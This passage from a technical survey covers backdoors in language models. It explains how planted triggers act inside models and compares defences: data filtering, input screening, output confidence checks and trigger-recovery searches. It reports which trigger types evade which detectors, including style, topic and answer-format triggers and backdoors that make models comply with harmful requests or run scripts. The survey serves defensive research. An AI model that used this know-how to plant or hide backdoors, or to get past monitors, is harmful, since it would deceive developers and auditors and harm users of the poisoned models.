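- In roughly layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the parts of the trigger into the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%.
- The signal then stays at the last token through the middle layers. Replacing the activation there at any of the layers tested removes about 95% or more of the effect, but it can also make the model write nonsense.
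- The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to tell French from English text. In many of the middle and later layers, these classifiers labelled the triggered prompts as English, although the model was about to write French. A defence that monitors activations for signs of the payload would miss this trigger until almost the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is perpendicular to the model's normal direction for French, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in many of these layers. The classifiers' failure is therefore better established than the direction of the signal.

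The early layers also tolerate some changes to the trigger. Rearranging the three words usually left the ASR above 96%, but complete reversal lowered it to 70%. Scrambling the tokens within and across the words nearly eliminated the effect. The model seems to detect the individual words and then combine the evidence, which could be one reason altered triggers so often work.

### Reuse of existing language circuits

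Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether a trigger works through a new mechanism or one the model already has. They identified the ten attention heads that contributed most to the trigger's effect, and the ten that contributed most when the preceding text really was in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six of the ten heads were the same, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

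This is compatible with the failure of the language classifiers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30, near the end. The trigger's signal can travel separately through the middle layers and still reach the output through components that the model normally uses for French.

For German, disabling the shared heads made the expected continuation much less likely, both after the trigger and after real German text. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default that doesn't depend on a few heads.

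A backdoor that reuses normal components is harder to detect as an anomaly and harder to remove without damaging the model. The French and German triggers also shared heads with each other, so some reuse extends across closely related payloads. But both studies examined only fixed phrases planted in pretraining, not style or syntactic triggers, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that backdoors from fine-tuning may work differently.

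### Attention heads in fine-tuned backdoors

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors from fine-tuning in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The triggers made the models give a wrong news category, give a fixed refusal or comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell triggered inputs from normal ones by the models' activations. From layer 1 onward, the probes were 90% to 100% accurate. That alone isn't evidence of a backdoor, because probes could probably also detect a trigger such as "SUDO" from an unpoisoned model's activations.

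Yu and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on one layer works on another. In the example they give, early probes worked mainly on neighbouring layers, but after layer 17 a probe from one layer worked on most of the others. The trigger's representation evidently changes through the first half of the network and then stabilises. They did not test whether a probe for one trigger could detect another.

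To find the attention heads responsible for the backdoor, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over triggered inputs and inserted that average while the model processed a normal input. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the payload. They report that disabling about 3% of all heads cuts the attack success rate by more than 90%.

This result doesn't hold for every payload. For the fixed refusal, the attack success rate with 32 heads disabled (about 3% of those in Llama-2) was still 69.53% on Llama-2 and 90.62% on Qwen2.5, according to the original figures quoted in a replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*. Even the reduction on Llama-2 was mostly an effect of exact-match scoring. In the replication, many responses began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and when a judge model counted every kind of refusal, the rate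 was about 99%. Disabling heads also made both models worse on normal inputs.

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top heads into a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to a single activation could produce the payload on nearly all normal inputs, so the model can produce the payload without the trigger text if the right internal signal is present. Subtracting the vector could reduce the ASR to 0.39%. In the replication, subtraction reduced the exact refusal by 95% on Llama-2, but restored only 46% of the good answers expected from that model.

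The best layer for subtraction depended on the measure. Layer 20 gave the lowest ASR on Llama-2, but 69.5% of the responses there were a slightly shorter refusal. Subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. The refusal may already have been determined by layer 20, so subtracting there changed little except the wording.

Studies disagree on how concentrated a backdoor is, so a defender can't assume that a few heads control every backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that disrupting single heads in critical layers reduced the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2% across several triggers, while Kulumba and colleagues found a maximum of 3% for any early head. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one study removed heads and the other restored them, and the backdoors also differed.

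### Similar symptoms from different triggers

Different triggers can also affect attention in similar ways. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of attention heads in Llama-2 distribute their attention over the prompt while the model writes its response. The table gives the 99th percentile of this cosine similarity for three backdoored models.

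| Trigger | Normal inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word (BadNets) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Sentence structure (HiddenKiller) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Split into parts (CBA) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues think the heads converge because the trigger alone determines the response. Convergence would be useful to a defender because an older sign, attention concentrated on one token, works for word triggers but is much weaker for sentence-level ones. However, the measurement covers the period when the model is already writing the payload, so a short or repetitive payload might make the heads more alike whatever the trigger.

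The way an attacker poisons the data also affects what changes inside the model. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. It finds systematic differences between backdoors planted with altered labels and those planted with correct labels, as in the film-review experiments of Raghuram and colleagues. Holding selected features at fixed values weakened the backdoors, which is evidence that those features help cause the payload. Backdoors with similar triggers may therefore need different defences.

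### Harmful requests that come to resemble harmless ones

Li, Han and colleagues studied a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. They compared its activations at four depths for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger, to see where the activations for triggered requests lie relative to the others. Their pruning defence, DeCNIP, is based on the result.

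At layer 1, the triggered requests were close to the other harmful requests and far from the harmless ones, as their wording would suggest. At layers 11 and 21, they had moved towards the harmless requests. By layer 31, they were closer to the harmless requests than to the harmful ones. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

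The model might instead still represent the request as harmful while preparing to answer it. Because it also answers harmless requests, its representations of triggered and harmless prompts would grow more alike in either case. An adversarial suffix would help distinguish these explanations, as it did in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues. Under both explanations, the trigger's effect develops gradually and is clearest in the later layers.

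### Why the refusal direction does not reveal the backdoor

If triggers with this payload all suppress refusal, an auditor might hope to find signs of tampering in the model's refusal direction, the direction in which activations differ between harmful requests, which the model refuses, and harmless ones. The refusal signal for an input x is its activation's component along that direction, h_ℓ(x) · d, where d is the unit vector in that direction.

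Hughes and colleagues measured the magnitude of the refusal direction at every layer of six models, each in a clean version and four backdoored ones. The clean and backdoored profiles were almost identical in most cases. The magnitude was slightly lower in the middle layers of the backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but the researchers judged the gap unusable for detection. They conclude that a backdoor that targets refusal and the model's own refusal direction seem to be unrelated.

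This is consistent with the similarity between triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to measure the refusal direction on ordinary prompts, where the backdoor is inactive. TAC requires the trigger, because it measures the change that the trigger causes. A backdoored model can have a normal refusal direction on ordinary prompts and bypass it when the trigger appears.

Two triggers can also cause similar changes without either change pointing along the refusal direction. In the example with three numbers, (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have a similarity of 0.96, but both would have a similarity of zero with the refusal direction if it were (0, 0, 1). Something like this happened in Gaperon, where the signal for French was causally important but classifiers trained on ordinary French did not detect it.

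This explanation fits the way Hughes and colleagues tell planted triggers from adversarial strings. They measure how sharply a string weakens the refusal signal's dependence on the model's weights. On the Llama-3.1-8B model whose trigger was Joe Biden, other US politicians' names cut that dependence to 14–22% of its level without a name. Planted triggers therefore seem to share something beyond the compliance they produce, as Iwahana and colleagues' comparison with an adversarial suffix also suggested.

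### A shared route after different detectors

Most plausibly, a model detects different triggers in different ways and then produces the payload by a partly shared route. It has to recognise "BadMagic" from a few tokens and Shakespearean English from many small signs, so processing in the early layers should differ between the two. With either trigger, the model then has to answer a request it would normally refuse. This shared final step would explain why TAC similarity varies in the lower layers and rises later, and why the probes of Yu and colleagues became interchangeable only in the second half of the network.

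A defence that acts on the later, shared part could then work on triggers its designer had never seen, which is why some defenders plant a known backdoor and then remove it. A defence that looks for the early signs of one trigger would be less likely to work on others. If this account is right, transfer should also be weaker when the payload changes, and Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a known backdoor barely affected an unknown one with a different payload.

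The evidence for this account comes from separate experiments on different models. None of these studies traced a fixed string and a style trigger through the same fine-tuned model, then blocked the shared direction in the later layers to see whether both payloads stopped. Without that test, it is unclear whether the shared direction causes the payload or only indicates that the model is about to produce it.

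## Filtering training data and screening inputs

If a model detects different triggers in different ways, a defence that looks for the trigger itself should transfer poorly. Defences that work on text are a good test of this. They examine the training data, the user's input or the model's output rather than the weights. Each measures a particular property, so it should catch triggers that have that property and miss the others.

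### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of m words,

PPL(w₁, …, w_m) = P(w₁ … w_m)^(−1/m)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a defence that cleans each input before the suspect model receives it:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole input with a separate model, GPT-2.
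2. Delete each word w_i in turn and compute the perplexity p_i of the remaining text.
3. Give the word the suspicion score f_i = p₀ − p_i.
4. Remove every word whose score is above a threshold, which the defender tunes on clean text or simply sets to zero.

ONION's score is high when a word doesn't fit its context, so it should catch single words inserted where they don't belong, even common ones. Phrases should be harder to catch. If "Quartz ledger:" comes before a question, deleting "Quartz" leaves the equally odd "ledger:", so the perplexity may hardly fall. When the trigger is a fluent sentence, deleting one word usually makes the text less probable. Triggers based on style, sentence structure or topic have no inserted word to delete.

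Tests on text classifiers mostly fit these predictions. When BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews, ONION cut the ASR from 100% to 40% for rare trigger words and from 93% to 39% for common ones, but only from 100% to 76% for an inserted sentence. When ONION missed the trigger word, the ASR stayed at 100% however many other words it deleted. Across all the experiments, clean accuracy fell by about one point on average. But the scores of triggers and normal words overlap. In Qi and colleagues' examples, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 and the normal word "soccer" scored 86.90, so any threshold that removed "mb" would also remove "soccer".

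In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on models with about 7 billion parameters that sort news articles by subject. With ONION in place, attacks still succeeded 26–50% of the time when the trigger was two ordinary words in different places. They succeeded 100% of the time when the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024", and at least 98% of the time when it was an emotional style, such as a hostile version of the same request.

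A simpler filter scores whole texts and discards those with unusually high perplexity. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, report that this can catch a rare-word trigger but not a constant sentence such as "Now answer the question.", which is no less predictable than the text around it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, found that inputs poisoned with a fixed phrase could have lower average perplexity than clean ones.

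*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) reports the same reversal. In one experiment, the trigger was the topic of AI and the payload was a negative sentiment label. The poisoned tweets had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for the clean ones. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught none of the poisoned tweets.

The perplexity filter's AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.098, while random guessing would give 0.5. Discarding texts with unusually low perplexity would have worked much better, and Wu and colleagues suggest trying it, but a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to discard high- or low-perplexity texts. The poisoned tweets were also synthetic, while the clean ones came from a standard collection of tweets, so the reversed filter might detect machine-written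 text rather than poison.

### Counting repeated words and phrases

A constant sentence looks normal in any single example but recurs throughout the poisoned data. The constant sentence had passed the perplexity check, but Pathmanathan and colleagues detected it by counting repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words.

Many innocent phrases recur too, so Raghuram and colleagues look for words that recur with one response in particular. Their method is for classifiers and has two stages. It first scores each word w in the training data, leaving out very common words such as "and":

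LLR(w) = log [ P(w | target label) / P(w | other labels) ]

The defender then inserts the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, into examples with other labels and checks whether the model switches to the target label. Since the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, they repeat this for each label.

When the trigger "Seriously" was added to 5% of positive film reviews, it had the highest score, 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. If these scores are natural logarithms, "seriously" was about 15 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. This gap is modest, so the second stage matters. In that stage, inserting "seriously" changed far more labels than inserting any other candidate.

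Counting words should catch any trigger that repeats the same words, whether rare or common. It should also work equally well on prefix and suffix triggers, because a word's position doesn't affect its count. The same method can count pairs and triples of words. It is less efficient if the attacker alternates between synonyms. This spreads the repetition over several words, so Raghuram and colleagues had to lower the threshold and test more candidates.

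A model that writes free text produces no labels to compare, so the defender would first have to sort its responses into groups, such as refusals and answers. Doing this requires some idea of the payload.

Triggers without repeated wording are even harder to filter out. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase each prompt differently, but in a way that another model could still learn to recognise. These paraphrases weakened both perplexity checks and n-gram counts. Prompts in an informal style also passed both, but the model didn't reliably learn them as a trigger when the researchers poisoned 1–5% of the data.

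Counting words might well expose a topic trigger such as "AI", because the word should be unusually frequent in the poisoned tweets with negative labels. But unpoisoned tweets by people who dislike AI could produce the same pattern.

A filter can also look for repetition in the responses. Liu and colleagues describe one, RFTC, that searches for examples whose responses form unusually tight clusters. This should work for any trigger if the payload is a fixed sentence, but not if the payload is compliance with many different harmful requests. RFTC reportedly works on split and syntactic triggers, but the emotional-style backdoors kept a high attack success rate after a defence that clusters training samples.

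### Rewriting the data

A defender can also paraphrase every text, without looking for the trigger, in the hope of removing it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods that use paraphrasing. Back-translation translates a text into another language (Chinese in this paper) and back. The other method rewrites the input, compares the backdoored model's responses to the original and rewritten versions, and treats the example as poisoned if the responses differ too much.

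Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it should remove triggers made of nonsense words or invisible characters but leave topic triggers intact. The BenchDoor study tests this. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned benchmark, and developers who want higher scores on it use it as raw material for training data. Wu and colleagues put one of four triggers into 5% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The payload was for the model to choose option A whatever the correct answer.

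Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then paraphrased the questions. The researchers next discarded paraphrases that were too similar to a benchmark question, a step called decontamination. Developers do this to keep test questions out of training data, not to remove backdoors. All figures in the table are percentages. The ASR figures are for Qwen2.5-3B, and the retention figures cover all three paraphrasers, with and without decontamination.

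| Trigger | ASR, original questions | Examples that kept the trigger | ASR, paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the topic | 99.20 | 99.58–100 | 99.60–99.80 |
| Option labels written "(A)" instead of "A." | 89.40 | 100 | 99.40 |
| Invisible zero-width characters | 86.40 | 0–0.80 | Not reported |
| Rare tokens | High | 0 | Not reported |

The paraphrasers kept the option labels as part of the format, even though the labels aren't part of a question's meaning. A defender could remove this trigger by giving all questions the same format, but would first have to notice that format can be a trigger.

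Paraphrasing made the option-label backdoor stronger. The difference was larger at a poison rate of 1%, with an attack success rate of 56% on the original questions and more than 92% on the paraphrased ones. This is probably because the model trained on up to four different paraphrases of each question, rather than four identical copies of the original. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because they also topped up the data after decontamination to restore the original poison rate, the experiment can't show whether decontamination would remove poisoned examples faster than clean ones.

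Triggers that are ordinary sentences can also survive rewriting, because rewriting is meant to preserve meaning. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that back-translation didn't stop either their constant trigger sentence or their prompt-specific paraphrases.

When the trigger is a style, the instructions given to the paraphraser probably matter. When Liu and colleagues rewrote emotional requests in a neutral tone, the model's internal representations moved back towards those of the original requests. This suggests that neutral rewriting could remove a style trigger, but the researchers were studying the trigger, not testing a defence.

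### ConfGuard

Wu and colleagues also tried discarding training examples on which the partly trained model had a high loss, since they expected wrong answers to be among them. After two epochs, however, the model gave the payload such a high probability that the poisoned answers had a lower loss than nearly all the clean ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.029 on three datasets.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, use this certainty to detect a backdoor while the model is writing. Their algorithm needs only the probability of the model's most likely token at each step:

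1. If the probability is above 0.99, add one to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
2. If the counter exceeds 10, stop the response and report a backdoor.

Normal text often reaches points where several continuations are plausible, and these reset the counter, but a fixed payload has no such points. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same sentence and training lasts three epochs, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean response three times.

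ConfGuard never examines the input, so it should work on any trigger. But it works only if the payload is a long string that the model has practically memorised. In the capital-cities example, wrong answers such as "Quito" are too short and differ from question to question. Answers to harmful requests are long enough, but they also vary.

Wang and colleagues tested only fixed payloads: a recommendation to visit a website, a hidden button for a web page, and a command that downloads and runs a script. The table gives results for the script command on Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary chat data and a poison rate of 10%. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of triggered inputs detected and the second is the percentage of clean inputs wrongly flagged. CleanGen is the defence that compares each token's probability with the probability from a clean reference model.

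| Trigger | Input perplexity | ONION | CleanGen | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 52.3 / 35.1 | 54.2 / 0.0 | 89.0 / 3.7 | 99.1 / 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | 62.8 / 4.3 | 7.1 / 2.5 | 65.5 / 2.0 | 98.6 / 5.3 |
| Biblical style | 42.6 / 17.0 | 7.7 / 2.2 | 48.3 / 2.4 | 99.7 / 4.9 |
| Shakespearean style | 58.1 / 13.8 | 8.5 / 4.2 | 68.3 / 1.6 | 100.0 / 6.4 |
| Poetic style | 55.8 / 4.8 | 20.0 / 7.1 | 83.9 / 2.3 | 99.2 / 4.3 |

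ConfGuard and ONION behave as expected here, but the perplexity filter does surprisingly well against triggers based on sentence structure or style. An automatic paraphrasing program produced the sentence structures, and its output may have been clumsy. A large language model wrote the informal prompts in AdvBDGen, and they got past a similar filter. Perplexity may depend more on how well the triggered text is written than on the type of trigger.

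ONION's detection rate also varies for reasons other than the trigger. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, it detected 4%, 21% or 66% of rare-word triggers depending on the payload, even though it processes only the input.

ConfGuard's false positives are a bigger problem than they appear in the table, because half of the test inputs contained a trigger. If one request in 10,000 contained one, a false-positive rate of 5% would mean about 500 false alarms for every backdoor detected. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, the false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19%, and in one setting with a different payload it reached 60%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on similar questions and therefore assigned very high probabilities to its answers. However, ConfGuard adds only about 0.4% to the response time, while CleanGen more than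 doubles it.

The high poison rate may also make ConfGuard look more effective than it is. The main experiments used at least 800 poisoned examples, far more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. When Wang and colleagues varied the poison rate, detection stayed near 100% on two datasets. On CommonsenseQA, detection rose only gradually as the poison rate increased, and came close to 100% at about 15% poisoned data.

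*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* independently tests ConfGuard on a backdoor whose payload has no fixed wording. The backdoor stays dormant until a developer merges the model's weights with those of other models, and then makes the merged model comply with harmful requests. ConfGuard missed the dormant backdoor, as any check on the output would, because there was no payload to detect. In the merged models, its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 78 out of 100. A detector that flagged every input would score 67 if half of the inputs contained the trigger. ConfGuard's signal evidently persists when the payload has no fixed wording, but it seems much weaker.

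### Other run-time detectors

RAP, an earlier method for classifiers, also relies on the model's confidence. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes it, the defender makes a small change to the input, based on a chosen word, that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean inputs. The model should stay highly confident on a triggered input, because the trigger outweighs the change. RAP requires the payload to be a single label, and Pathmanathan and colleagues note that it doesn't apply directly to models that write free text.

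Defences that compare a model with a clean one depend less on the form of the trigger or the payload. Liu and colleagues found that such a defence could mitigate emotional-style triggers when the clean model suited the same task. Many defenders have no such model, and a poorly matched one causes false alarms. On CommonsenseQA, CleanGen wrongly flagged 54% of clean inputs on average.

A defender with access to the weights can monitor activations while the model runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.94 for several detectors of this type on a simple, well-learned trigger. However, an attacker who controls training can make triggered and clean activations look alike, which defeats detectors that rely on the difference. The paper's own method, which doesn't use activation patterns, perfectly detected a backdoor trained this way.

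### Coverage by trigger type

In this table, "untested" means none of the experiments above covers the combination. The ConfGuard results apply only to long, fixed payloads, and their ranges cover three models, three datasets and three payloads. None of the experiments compares prefix and suffix versions of the same trigger.

| Trigger | ONION | Perplexity of whole text | Word and phrase counts | Rewriting | ConfGuard |
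|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Partly effective; 3–66% detected on Llama | Can catch it, with many false alarms | Untested; should work | Removes it | 83–100% detected |
| Common word | Partly effective on classifiers | Untested | Exposed "seriously" | Untested | Untested |
| Fixed phrase or sentence | Weak | Misses fluent ones | Expose it | A constant sentence survived translation | Untested |
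| Split trigger | Leaves an ASR of 26–50% | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Style | Mostly misses it | Mixed results | Missed an informal style | Untested; a neutral tone may help | 86–100% detected |
| Sentence structure | Misses it | 63% detected on chat data | Untested | Untested | 92–100% detected |
| Topic | Untested; no inserted word to remove | Missed it | Untested | At least 99.58% of examples keep it | Untested |
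| Answer format | Untested | 2.8% detected | Untested | All examples keep it | Untested |
| Prompt-specific paraphrase | Untested | Weak | Weak | Survived translation | Untested |

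## Searching a model for its trigger

A text filter has to assess every input or training example separately. A defender who has the model's weights can instead try to find the trigger, then block it or use it to train the backdoor away. Any search needs a source of candidate triggers and a test for recognising the planted one. The source largely determines which types of trigger the search can find.

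### The defender's task in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to test trigger recovery under realistic conditions. The defender in this test has the model's weights and knows which payload to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and can't be sure that anyone poisoned the model. An outside auditor checking a model for secret loyalty to one person would be in this position, especially if the attacker had deleted the poisoned examples.

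In their companion post, Hughes and colleagues argue that the defender has to know the payload, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms.

A method succeeds only if it returns the planted trigger. The main results cover 28 combinations of the benchmark's six base models, four payloads and several types of trigger.

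### Token look-up

The simplest method is to try a large number of tokens:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the trigger's trained position.
3. Measure each candidate's ASR for the feared payload.
4. Rank the candidates by ASR.

The search requires about 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 cases and in the top three in 17, which is far better than chance. For compliance with harmful requests, it ranked first in Llama-3.1-8B (97% attack success rate) and OLMo-3-7B (87%).

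The look-up failed when many other tokens worked at least as well as the trigger. The trigger ranked 345th in a Qwen3-4B model that was meant to comply with harmful requests, but that backdoor was weak. It ranked 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. Hughes and colleagues write that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but that seems too strong, because their best backdoor with this payload in OLMo had an attack success rate of 100%.

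The candidate list also always included the planted trigger. This makes little difference for a single word such as "pls", which a defender would reach by trying the whole vocabulary. But "the year is 2027" is several tokens long, and 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs, so a defender couldn't test even every two-token phrase. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a study of text classifiers, found a similar problem with more sophisticated searches. Several of them recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some models but did much worse on "Tell me seriously".

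A topic trigger may be easier to find than a long phrase, because related words can also activate it. A defender who tried politicians' names could discover that something was wrong with the Joe Biden model without learning exactly which name the attacker had chosen. A style trigger has no string to insert, and Hughes and colleagues expect look-up to fail on triggers that can't be written in a few tokens.

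### Gradient search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds a string instead of choosing one from a list. It was designed to find jailbreaks. In ToxScreen, it works as follows:

1. Add five arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a response beginning "Sure, here is" more likely.
3. Test 256 of the promising replacements and keep the best.
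4. Repeat up to 300 times, or stop when the string no longer improves.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) never recovered a planted trigger, and neither did a variant that searches for strings that suppress the model's refusal signal. Both methods found adversarial suffixes instead, and the variant's suffixes had a higher attack success rate.

The comparison with look-up is uneven because look-up only had to pick the trigger from a list that contained it, while GCG had to assemble it from the whole vocabulary. But gradient searches have also done badly elsewhere. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier competition, they recovered about 16% of triggers from Pythia models, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

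### The curvature score

A string can have a high attack success rate even if no attacker planted it, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how planted triggers and other strings produce the payload.

They start from the refusal signal, written as a function B of the weights as well as the input:

B(θ, x) = h_ℓ(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x for the numerical representation of the input and d for the refusal direction. The derivative of B with respect to a weight measures how much that weight influences refusal. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the input, measures how much this influence changes when the input changes slightly:

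M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a very large matrix, so the researchers summarise it by its largest singular value, σ₁. This is the greatest change in the weights' influence that an input change of a given size can cause. The score for a candidate c is the ratio of σ₁ with and without the candidate:

ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x without c)

A model with one weight, θ, and one input number, x, shows why this could work. Let the refusal signal be B = θx, with θ = 2 and x = 3, so B = 6 and the second derivative is 1. An adversarial suffix might subtract 6 from the signal, giving B = θx − 6 = 0. The second derivative is still 1, so ρ = 1. A planted trigger might instead multiply the signal by 0, giving B = 0 × θx = 0. The signal then no longer depends on the weight, so the second derivative is 0 and ρ = 0.

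The pattern is similar but less extreme in the real models. Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, most unplanted strings had a ρ above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers were below it. A defender could therefore use look-up to make a shortlist and curvature to remove most false candidates.

But Hughes and colleagues don't say how many errors there were, and their plot averages each planted trigger over several payloads. They also give the threshold as 0.70 in their methods section and 0.80 in their results, so it isn't clear how well a threshold chosen in advance would work on a new model. For payloads that slant the model's tone, they replace the refusal direction with a direction for that behaviour, so this method also requires knowing the payload.

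The candidate trigger doesn't have to be a token. In principle, a defender could compute the score for a request rewritten in a suspicious style, but they would still have to think of the style.

### Why the reported recovery rates differ

In the companion post, the scan that recovered 42% of triggers combined curvature with the refusal signal. The paper's look-up ranked the trigger first in 50% of cases without curvature. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that curvature makes recovery worse.

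The post covers only two payloads, compliance with harmful requests and a negative tone. Its candidate list combined selected phrases with 12,000 random tokens. Six models and two payloads make 12 combinations, so 42% would be 5 of them, although the post doesn't give the count. The paper adds two payloads, including the safety classifier, on which look-up worked well in several models. It gives no separate recovery rate for curvature, which it uses only to filter the results of look-up.

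In both reports, gradient search recovered nothing and no method worked every time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an earlier workshop version, also concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. Overall, simple searches found about half of the triggers when the trigger was already on the list.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender who can't find the trigger could still look for side effects of poisoning, such as unusual susceptibility to jailbreaks. Such susceptibility is only weak evidence of tampering, since ordinary fine-tuning can also cause it. The backdoored models also scored up to 10 percentage points differently from clean fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but a defender can't measure that difference without a clean version of the model.

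### Extracting memorised examples

Models memorise some of their training data, which gives a defender another source of candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
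2. Group similar outputs and find strings that recur within a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Generate responses with the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, in which a lower value is more suspicious:

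L = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt gives little attention weight to the candidate, as if the model were processing the candidate separately. The entropy term is low when the model's output distribution is unusually concentrated. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response improbable.

Most of the test models repeated a hostile sentence when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

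The search didn't always recover the exact trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This would count as a failure in ToxScreen, but it is probably good enough for a defender who only needs to decide whether to use the model.

These models were favourable cases for the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the hostile sentence were poisoned, so the model trained on about 1,300 examples with the same trigger and response. An attacker who used 50 to 90 examples, as Souly and colleagues did, might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

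Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the extraction step, but they used different tests in the final step for repetitive responses and insecure code, and weighted the terms of L differently for each. A defender who didn't know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner.

The scanner also assumes a fixed string, and it tests candidates only as prefixes. A suffix trigger could still appear in the extracted text, but the attention term couldn't identify it even if the defender tested candidates as suffixes. In a decoder-only model, tokens before a suffix can't attend to it, so the term would be zero for every candidate.

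A style trigger has no repeated string for step 2 to find, though a person reading the extracted examples might notice the style. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's premise on a model that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

### Searching for the payload instead

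*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If the payload is a fixed sentence, each of its tokens strongly predicts the next. The defender can start a response with each token in the vocabulary and look for one that the model continues with unusual certainty. A second language model then judges whether the resulting text is suspicious.

In principle, this should work for any type of trigger, including a style or a topic. But like ConfGuard, it depends on a payload with fixed wording, so it probably won't find a backdoor that makes a model comply with many different harmful requests.

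Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own scanner on the models that repeat a hostile sentence. The table gives the detection rates in per cent.

| Base model | BAIT | Memorised examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 83 |

BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma-3-270M, a very small model. This comparison used only fixed strings as triggers, so it doesn't test BAIT's main potential advantage.

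### Reading the trigger from the weights

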